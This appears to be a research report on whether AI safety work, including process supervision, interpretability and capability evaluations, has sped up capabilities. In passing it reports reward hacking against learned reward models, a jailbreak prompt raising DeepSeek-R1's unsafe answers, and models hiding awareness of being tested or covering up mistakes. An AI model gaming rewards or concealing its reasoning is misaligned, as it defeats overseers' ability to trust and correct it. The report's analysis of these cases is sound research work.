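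Researchers quickly adopted process supervision to improve mathematical performance. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) replaced expensive human labels with automatic ones. DeepSeek also tried process rewards while developing R1, but gave up on them. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define. They were also hard to check, since automatic labels could be poor and human labels didn't scale. DeepSeek also found that using a learned reward model to judge the steps inevitably led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning better. It agreed that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but decided they weren't worth the extra computing in large-scale training.

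This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because process supervision worked where Lightman and colleagues had tested it and worked poorly for DeepSeek in a use they had not tested. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work. Other developers may have had more success, but a company that keeps its training methods private might not report it.

In 2026, researchers were still trying to get detailed feedback on each step without reward hacking. According to *VeriGate* (2026), process reward models help models learn more efficiently but should not be relied on as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step against fixed rules, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels.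 It trains a model to think through a solution and then judge whether the result is right, and rewards only the final judgment. The model gets better at spotting bad steps because that helps it judge the result. Uesato and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2022, when reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels.

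The case for the fourth step is weak, because somebody would probably have tried step-by-step rewards for mathematics soon anyway. DeepMind and OpenAI published their comparisons within six months of each other, though the two weren't fully independent, since Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Uesato and colleagues also mention a similar method from 2022 that labelled steps by matching intermediate results instead of asking people.

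### Critics, rubrics and debate

A process reward model scores each step of an answer. A critic model writes out what is wrong with the answer, which a human overseer can read and check. That makes critics a tool for scalable oversight, but a developer could also use them to filter out bad answers. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), earlier research found that process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in the standard sets, and did worse than language models prompted to act as critics. This suggests that critics can judge reasoning better, but it doesn't show that training against a critic produces a better model.

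There are some signs that critics have been used in training itself. Lightman and colleagues prepared their large models on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, of which roughly 500 million were "critiques grading data", but they didn't test what this data contributed. The clearest recent example is the 2026 work on outcome-only training, which uses reinforcement learning to produce a better judge, though that is only half of what a developer would want. DeepSeek found that a language model could grade answers reliably during training if it had the correct answer to compare them with. Scalable oversight is very different, because nobody has the correct answer. For critics as an oversight method, this evidence supports the second step at most, and only for checking answers.

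Rubric-based rewards are meant for tasks with no single right answer. Someone writes a list of criteria, a language model checks an answer against each one, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For a question about chest pain, for example, a rubric might add four points for telling the user to seek urgent care, add two for asking about other symptoms, and subtract three for naming a diagnosis too confidently. An answer that recommends urgent care but names a diagnosis too confidently would earn one point.

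Developers have good reason to want rubric-based rewards. DeepSeek wrote that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A rubric may be harder to exploit because it breaks one vague judgment into several smaller ones. But R1's helpfulness reward came from overall comparisons between answers, not from a rubric, so R1 isn't evidence that developers adopted rubrics.

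Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, has the closest ties to safety research of the three. Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. DeepSeek's account of R1 lists rewards for correct answers, format, consistent language, helpfulness and safety, and none of these resembles debate. That rules out debate for one model from early 2025, but it is little evidence of what other developers have done since. To grade debate or rubrics, an assessor would need a developer's report that names the technique, and ideally a comparison with the same training without it.

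### The parts that developers left out

Lightman and colleagues hoped that if process supervision improved performance, developers would adopt it and also get its safety benefits, mainly that the model would learn to reason in ways people had approved. DeepSeek deliberately took the opposite approach with R1-Zero, rewarding correct answers without constraining the content of the reasoning, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

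To fix this in R1, DeepSeek then added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though the reward made the model slightly worse in a test. Developers will evidently accept a modest alignment tax when users can see the benefit. Readable reasoning also helps an overseer, but only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which this reward didn't measure.

DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward model, which learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions. Adding a jailbreak prompt raised this to 85.9%, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. A developer can evidently use the RLHF toolkit to build a much more useful model and still end up with one that is easier to misuse.

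## Interpretability: what was later adopted for performance

RLHF is a training method, so developers can use it directly. Interpretability mostly produces findings about existing models, and these findings improve performance only if someone uses them to design something new. The clearest example is Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, which influenced several language models released in 2025 but probably accounts for less of their performance than the citations suggest.

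### Induction heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. They contain attention heads, components that look back from the current token to earlier ones and copy information from them. Suppose a text contains the phrase "Hakuna Matata means no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no". A transformer can predict the next word in two steps:

1. A head in an early layer gives every token a record of the token before it, so "worries" carries the record "no".
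2. When the model reaches the second "no", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that carries the record "no". It finds "worries" and makes that word more likely to come next.

An induction head can't work without an earlier attention head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that an induction head attends to a token based on which token came just before it, and that this information isn't available at the attended token's position until an earlier head copies it there.

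On its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes the paper as exploring the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up facts and patterns from its prompt without further training. To test this, the researchers switched heads off one at a time. Switching off most other kinds of head seemed to increase in-context learning, but this was partly an effect of how they measured it, because a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from its context.

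Later work supports the basic finding. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) switched off up to 100 of the strongest induction heads in newer models, and the same number of random heads for comparison. Without the induction heads, the models were much less likely to continue a repeated sequence with the right token. The effect was clearest in Llama, Meta's model family.

### What H3 took from them

Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Its cost grows with the square of the text's length, n², so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times the computation. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a running summary, called the state, and updating it with each token:

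new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the model learns. If they stay the same throughout the text, a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can compute all the outputs together. The amount of computation then grows as n log n, so going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies it by about 13 instead of 100.

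In 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave them two small tests based on the induction-heads work. In the induction test, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and had to answer "2". The older designs did badly, so Fu and colleagues built a new layer, H3, to pass both tests:

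output = Q × memory(previous(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input that the layer learns to compute. "Previous" is a state space model that passes on recent tokens, and "memory" is another that stores information for the rest of the text. Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When the layer reads "3", previous(K) shows that the token before it was "a", and the multiplication lets "3" into memory. When "a" comes up again, multiplying by Q lets the "3" out. This closely resembles what the two attention heads do.

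The first two columns below are for small two-layer models. The last two show perplexity for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | Not reported |
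| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | Not applicable |

Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points of perplexity, so the diagnosis from interpretability was useful. But when both designs kept two attention layers, the gap shrank to 0.2, probably because the attention layers could do the recall and it mattered much less whether the other layers could. The paper's most striking result was a hybrid that beat the transformer by a full point, but this hybrid would have been nearly as good with Gated State Spaces in place of H3.

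Most of H3's other ingredients came from elsewhere. The n log n scaling came from earlier state space research, although people worried about spillover sometimes credit it to H3. The multiplications came from linear attention, an approximation of ordinary attention that takes less compute. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer because a state space model doesn't have to attend to all the earlier text for each new token.

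Even the recall test predates the induction-heads paper. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, and Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trace the idea back to 1969. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) nevertheless credits the induction-heads paper with introducing the task. An assessor who counted citations would therefore credit interpretability with introducing a test that it only made popular. Interpretability research contributed a reason to think that the test measured something important about language models.

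### Hyena and a test that was too easy

Two months after H3, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised its design in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They chose their test tasks from "recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder, for example by using more distinct tokens. They also cited the induction-heads paper as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which suggested that something that needs less compute could replace attention.

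The compute Hyena needs also grows roughly as n log n. It was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000. At 335 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. By the formula used earlier for efficiency gains, that saving would put the field about four weeks ahead if every developer adopted it and nobody else would have found it.

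The saving did not hold in a stronger comparison. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including Poli, trained 17 models with the same data and equipment. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena used about a fifth less compute than a transformer built to a more modern recipe, but its perplexity was worse (10.07 against 9.44). Recall was the main problem. Across the designs they compared, tokens that repeated an earlier, fairly rare pair of words made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

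H3 and Hyena had both passed recall tests, but those tests had only one question per text, always in the same place, and used a small vocabulary. The researchers had identified an important ability, but their tests for it were too easy, because real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Later designs did better on harder versions of the tests. *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) reports 98% accuracy for Hyena's successor, MultiHyena, on a recall test where Hyena scored 65%.

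A four-week estimate based on the Hyena paper would have been almost entirely wrong. Before converting a reported efficiency gain into time, an assessor should check whether anyone has reproduced it against a good baseline.

### Mamba and the models companies released

In the 2023 forum discussion of H3, a commenter, apparently Lawrence Chan, played down the case. He acknowledged that capability researchers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew, none of the resulting advances had contributed to the best models or held up at larger scale. He thought most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail in this way, with exceptions such as attention and better ways of encoding a token's position. He also warned against concluding much from the absence of lasting advances credited to interpretability, because few capability advances of any kind last and a single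 one that does could matter a lot.

He seems to have been right about H3 and Hyena themselves. But in December 2023, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a much more successful design. Dao had also worked on H3. In earlier state space models, the numbers that control the state are the same for every token, so the model can't selectively retain a name and ignore a filler word. Mamba calculates some of these numbers from the current token, so what it retains can depend on the token.

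Gu and Dao motivated this "selection" with two small tests, an induction-heads task and selective copying. The second modified an older test unrelated to interpretability. They also adapted their basic building block from H3. In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

A part of H3 that does the same job as the early head in an induction pair survives in Mamba. H3 needed to see the previous token, and each Mamba layer has a "short convolution", which mixes the current token with the three before it. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested what it does. They trained small models on texts with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The best models of each type gave the right answer these average probabilities:

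| Design | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 100% |
| Based (2024) | 98.9% |
| Mamba | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 85.3% |
| Hyena | 29.9% |
| H3 | 1.8% |

When the researchers removed Mamba's short convolution, or shortened it to cover only the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. Extending the convolution to cover one earlier token was enough for Mamba to learn it. Interventions inside the model showed that the convolution links each key to its value and the state space part retrieves the value later. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found something similar in a Mamba model trained on ordinary language, where the convolution in one layer moves names forward by one position.

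Mamba may not always need the short convolution, though. On a second task, where a key and its value could be further apart, it learned to use two layers instead, much as a transformer does. Short convolutions are also common, and designers could have tried them for other reasons. These experiments show that Mamba relies on an induction-like mechanism, but not that its designers needed the 2022 paper to find it.

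By 2025, companies were releasing models that used architectures descended from this work. IBM's Granite 4.0 and several of Nvidia's Nemotron models combine many Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a related design, Gated DeltaNet, in three-quarters of its layers. Chan's judgement that nothing had lasted was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date for the architecture. None of these was the strongest model of its time. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how far the approach has spread.

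It is much harder to show that the interpretability result made these models better. All three are hybrids, and in the H3 experiment, two attention layers removed most of the benefit of designing for recall. That comparison used small models and H3, so it can't show whether the same is true of Mamba. An assessor would want to compare large hybrids with and without selection, and would still have to decide how much of the idea of selection to credit to induction heads. Gu and Dao mention earlier attempts at special cases of selection. They say the main obstacle was computing it efficiently, which they solved with an algorithm suited to the memory of modern chips.

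Replaceability weakens the case further, because any team trying to improve state space models could have found the recall problem without looking inside the models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues did so by comparing predictions on ordinary text. But they already knew about the induction-heads work, and several of them came from the same Stanford group as H3, so they didn't discover the problem independently.

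The induction-heads result clearly reached the first step of the four-step scale used for RLHF and, through H3, the second. The architecture has reached the third step, but there is only weak evidence that the result itself contributed to that, and even weaker evidence for the fourth step. Nobody has measured how much time the result saved capability developers.

The influence also took a long time to reach products. H3 came nine months after Anthropic's paper, Mamba another year later, and the models above more than a year after that. A funder who checked for spillover two years after the original result would have found two promising papers and no products. The research continues in papers such as *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), which changes attention itself so that induction heads can form in smaller and shallower networks. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in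 Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) studies the recall problem and cites the induction-heads paper.

### Attention sinks and other candidates

Some interpretability researchers think the field deserves more credit for improving performance. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability. His examples include H3 and Based, better steering of models, and a 2013 method for seeing what image classifiers respond to, which led to a record-setting classifier. He gives no figures for any of them. Potts also co-wrote the 2025 comparison above, in which Based did very well and H3 almost completely failed.

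One of his stronger examples is the study of attention sinks. Many language models direct a lot of attention at the first token of a text, even when that token is meaningless. Each head's attention has to add up to 100%, so when nothing relevant is available, the attention has to go somewhere harmless. In 2023, researchers found that a model processing a very long text breaks down if it discards the first few tokens to save memory, but stays stable if it keeps just four of them.

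OpenAI later built a similar idea into gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Each attention head has a learned number that takes a share of the attention that would otherwise all go to tokens. If a head scores two irrelevant tokens equally, ordinary attention gives each of them 50%. If the learned number has eight times the weight of each token, the tokens get only 10% each and the head has little effect. This is better evidence of adoption by a leading developer than anything in the H3 story, although it doesn't show how much the change improved gpt-oss's performance.

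A related discovery is that language models contain outlier values, a few numbers far larger than the rest, which cause trouble when developers round the numbers to save memory. Researchers found that vision models also had outlier values, in some unimportant patches of an image where the model was storing general information. They added a few blank "register" tokens to hold that information instead, and performance improved.

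Work on attention sinks, outlier values and registers came mostly from people trying to make models cheaper or better. Potts counts it because he defines interpretability broadly, as any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave. That definition is fair for arguing about whether analysis is useful, but these weren't safety projects, so their gains don't count as capability spillover. Although his list adds little to the record of spillover so far, it shows that understanding a network can help people improve it, which raises the estimate of spillover from future safety work on the same subjects.

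Activation steering has closer ties to safety. A researcher finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some property, such as honesty, and pushes the activity in that direction while the model runs. One version, inference-time intervention, raised the share of truthful answers that Alpaca, a small language model, gave on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. TruthfulQA scores usually rise with general capability, as the 2024 benchmark study found, but here the researchers got the model to use more of what it already represented, rather than training a more knowledgeable one.

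*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions that researchers have to train. This makes steering easier, including for people who want better performance. Steering can't easily add knowledge or skill that a model lacks, which limits the spillover to capabilities, but it may bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Open Philanthropy had that use in mind when it asked for white-box methods that get the best performance out of a model.

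Researchers can also use interpretability to shape training. In 2025, Anthropic described "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Developers can use them to flag training examples that would strengthen a bad trait, or to steer the model during training to keep it from acquiring the trait. The steering caused little loss on MMLU, so a before-and-after test would have found almost no spillover. But the same method of selecting data could be used to improve capabilities. For example, a developer who found a direction for careful mathematical reasoning could look for training examples that strengthen it. It would be evidence of spillover if this produced a better model than ordinary data selection, which already works well without interpretability.

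### Whether better tools would spill over more

The record so far is fairly reassuring, but interpretability hasn't achieved much for safety either, as a critic in the 2023 discussion replied to people who cited the lack of lasting capability gains. If usefulness for capabilities is proportional to usefulness for alignment, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggested, the lack of gains may only mean that the tools were weak. A tool that could find and repair a model's bad goals would probably also help find and repair its bad reasoning.

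While interpretability tools are weak, the fact that none have been adopted for performance proves little. Consider a hypothetical assessor who is at first undecided whether safety uses of interpretability can be separated from capability uses or the two grow together.

| | Chance of a clean record if separable | Chance if they grow together | Belief in separability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
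| Weak tools | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Strong tools | 95% | 20% | 83% |

With weak tools, the assessor has learned almost nothing. With strong tools, the same clean record would be good evidence.

Potts gave some support to the view that the tools were still weak. In August 2025, he thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that most safety gains came from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. For example, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody needed to find a circuit to fix it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where they could measure progress.

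The critic proposed that researchers choose a narrower target, the values of models, and publish mainly the results relevant to those values. He compared Anthropic's work on how transformers function in general, which had inspired capability papers, with research that steered models to learn about their values. Broad exploration turns up whatever is easiest to find, and he thought most of that would be useful for capabilities, because capability problems are easier and more people work on them.

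Other participants raised two good objections. First, if capability problems are easy because they have many solutions, another solution adds little, while the first workable solution to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. Second, targeted research addresses only known problems, while a general understanding of models might reveal problems nobody has thought to look for. Two examples of research, one of them only months old at the time, were also too few to establish a pattern.

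A narrow target limits a project's findings more than its methods. Knowing that a certain direction in a model corresponds to deception is of little use for improving the model's programming, but the method for finding that direction may work equally well for programming. An assessor should therefore consider findings and methods separately, and expect low spillover from a targeted project only if its methods are already public or don't carry over to other skills.

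In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to narrower research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, models were getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic needed to investigate real incidents of bad behaviour. Lindsey didn't present the change as a way to avoid spillover, but the critic would probably have welcomed it.

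The team's newer tools are also more useful for safety. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activity into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

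Interpretability tools are becoming strong enough to be useful, so the proportionality argument implies that uses for performance should start to appear. For example, a safety investigator can use a description of what a model was thinking when it covered up a mistake, and a capability team could use the same kind of description to study why a model gave up on a proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so anyone can try this. Lindsey's team also still does basic research on how models generalise from their training, which is as broad a subject as induction heads were.

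If Anthropic used these tools to improve performance, it would have commercial reasons not to publish the result. Outside developers are more likely to report such uses. But induction heads took a long time to reach products, so a lack of reports in the first year or two would be only weak evidence of how much spillover there will eventually be.

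## Evaluations: how safety tests become development targets

Unlike most interpretability findings, a new test of AI capabilities is immediately useful to developers, who need such tests to find out whether a change to a model has worked. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR founder Beth Barnes explained that her team starts from a specific way AI could do harm and looks for the experiment that would reveal most about it. People who make ordinary benchmarks often have no such threat in mind. Both kinds of test produce a score that developers can try to raise.

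### How a test can speed up development

The most familiar mechanism is competition over a published score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a custom that has driven much of machine learning, in which researchers set some data aside as a test, rank models on it and let model builders compete. Developers also run benchmarks frequently during development to see how a model is doing, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). If only a safety team's new test shows a difference between two training recipes, the test helps the developer choose the better one, even if nobody trains on its questions.

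The test's tasks can also become training material. A test for AI agents usually consists of a simulated computer, a task and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same things, so a developer can train on the tasks or generate thousands of similar ones. A model that memorises the answers gets a better score without getting better at anything else. But training on many similar tasks can cause capability spillover by teaching the model a real skill.

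To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators first have to get its best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes an early example. To test whether a language model could copy itself and acquire resources, Barnes's team wrote a small amount of code that let the model run programs, in effect turning it into an agent. Commercial coding agents work on the same principle, but other people built agents independently at about the same time, so evaluators probably deserve little credit for the idea. By 2026 METR was also using companies' agents, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* links to measurements it made with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

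Finally, a striking result can attract money and talent. This can affect the whole field, because people who never run the test can still respond to its result. Keeping the tasks secret does nothing to prevent this.

### GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which David Rein and seven coauthors released in November 2023. Rein, who now works at METR, said in an interview (*The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, The Transcript Desk) that scalable oversight was a major motivation. Scalable oversight experiments need questions whose answers the researcher can check but the person supervising the AI can't. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists got 65% right, while skilled non-specialists got 34% after more than half an hour per question with full use of the web. Most developers report scores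 on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. GPQA Diamond was the second most popular of the 231 benchmarks, behind a mathematics competition, and the most popular among American and European developers. Few benchmarks become this popular, and 38.5% of the 231 appeared in only one model release. Even those were benchmarks that a developer had chosen to highlight, so a typical new safety benchmark probably gets less attention still.

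Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 198 questions, a score that high has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test can no longer separate the leading models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. GPQA has also become less useful for its original purpose of studying oversight. The best model gets only about seven questions wrong, which leaves few errors for an overseer to catch, though researchers can still experiment with weaker models.

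Developers clearly use GPQA to measure their models, but there is little evidence that it made models better at science any sooner. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own test runs and found no significant differences. This suggests that developers report their results honestly, but it can't show how they trained their models, because a model that had seen the questions would score well in both sets of results.

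### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. The length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR times people on software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that one can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute one.

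Some of the longest tasks come from RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, where each task takes a person at least eight hours. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein explains that METR is mainly concerned about AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up very rapidly, so it wants to know how close they are to doing that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

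People with very different aims now cite this result. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which informs governments. According to an unofficial wiki page, *METR*, Anthropic has compared it with its own data on how long a task Claude can handle. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and extrapolated METR's trend to 2037, when agents would complete tasks that take a human expert a century. METR (2026) is much more cautious, putting the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

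No developer seems to have said publicly that it trains on METR's tasks, but training for them would not be difficult. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in this range and had published their topics. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly targeted in its Codex models. A developer could order training data on these subjects from a vendor. The post doesn't accuse developers of doing this to improve their METR results, since they have other reasons to want the same skills.

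Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of the original suite, had public solutions, which METR acknowledges. Transformer thinks leading models have almost certainly trained on them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives some evidence that this doesn't explain the trend. About 15% of METR's updated suite was public by then, and models typically did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones. Memorised answers would have helped only on the public tasks. Training on similar tasks would have raised scores on both, though, and Rein thinks models' training data is closer to METR's tasks than either is to randomly chosen real work.

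### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Whether it counts as a safety project is debatable, but its purpose is close to METR's, which is to help people understand what AI can do. Unlike METR's work, it was funded by an AI developer. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

| Date | Event | What the public knew about OpenAI's role |
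|---|---|---|
| Before November 2024 | OpenAI commissions 300 problems, and Epoch asks for permission to disclose this | Nothing; many of the mathematicians writing problems didn't know either |
| November 2024 | Epoch announces the benchmark | Nothing |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model, with a record score | That OpenAI had supported the work |
| January 2025 | Epoch responds to criticism | That OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions |

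OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions except for a "holdout" set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. This set wasn't ready when OpenAI announced o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI already had many of the solutions by then. It also reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

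Epoch had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the company would not train on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI could still have used them to choose between versions of a model, but it denied this too, saying that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all". That is plausible, since Epoch only started collecting problems a few months before OpenAI announced o3.

A comparison with the holdout set could reveal training on the solutions, but only if the effect was large. If a model's true score is 25%, the standard error is about 6 points on the 50 holdout problems and about 3 points on the other 250. The gap between the two scores would have to be roughly 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A score of 30% on the problems OpenAI could study and 20% on the holdout would be suspicious, but the difference could still be due to chance.

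Epoch can't share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so other developers can't easily train on them. This confines the spillover to OpenAI, but OpenAI was already among the leading developers, and independent researchers can't use the solutions to check its results.

### Whether the tests caused the progress

Scores on these tests rose quickly, but they might have done so even if no developer had looked at the tests. Barnes notes that people often build benchmarks from tasks that current models are unusually bad at, and models tend to catch up on these as they improve in general. She thinks developers also create synthetic data aimed at such benchmarks, so a fast rise can have both causes.

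The time horizons METR measures were rising long before it published its graph. They grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have recently grown about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post links the faster growth to the rising share of computing power that developers spend on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow when that share can't rise much further. METR had already noticed signs of faster growth in its 2025 paper, which analysed models that developers had built before they could have seen the graph.

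The best evidence of models training on a test comes from SWE-bench Verified, 500 coding problems that OpenAI selected from a larger benchmark in August 2024. OpenAI tracks this kind of skill under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Developers came to report scores on the test routinely when they launched models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

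OpenAI stopped reporting the score because gains increasingly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data. This is partly reassuring for someone worried about spillover, because a model that has memorized a fix from 2022 scores higher without getting much better at fixing anything new.

Training on a test's tasks, or on imitations of them, produces a real gain in capabilities if the model also gets better at work the test doesn't cover. A developer could check this by training two similar models, one with those tasks and one without, and comparing them on such work. No developer seems to have published this comparison for GPQA, METR's tasks or FrontierMath.

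When a model improves on only one test, that suggests the developer targeted the test, but also that the work did little to improve other capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves out models that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because their scores would misrepresent their general capability. GPQA scores don't show this pattern. They were closely correlated with general capability in the 2024 benchmark study, and Rein recalls that METR found similar doubling times for GPQA, other question-answering tests and its own tasks. But these tests are all well known, so developers could have been targeting several at once.

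Developers' own statements are the remaining source. In a forum discussion of METR's graph, a commenter who apparently works at a leading laboratory wrote that his company cares about long tasks and AI research skills, but that METR's benchmark has nothing to do with it. He added that ordinary users choose a product without knowing its benchmark results. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert also says that scores matter less than they used to. When Anthropic and OpenAI released Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed too little to settle which model to use. The commenter has an interest in saying that his company doesn't chase benchmarks, but Lambert's observation makes the claim more believable.

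### The argument over publishing capability results

In 2023, at the request of Barnes's team, then called ARC Evals, Christiano made the best-known case for publishing. He thought people were likely to underestimate AI systems. A laboratory that underestimates its model will spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model can't recognise a test. Governments mostly react to dangerous capabilities they know about. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

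He expected the harm from faster progress to be much smaller. The people pushing hardest for progress already work with the models every day, so published results mostly inform everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5–10 times as large as the harm.

Part of his argument was that progress on agents today uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, when each day would be worth about twice as much because more people would be working on risks. The loss of one day and the gain of 0.5 × 2 cancel out. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days, so the net effect could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, measured in today's days.

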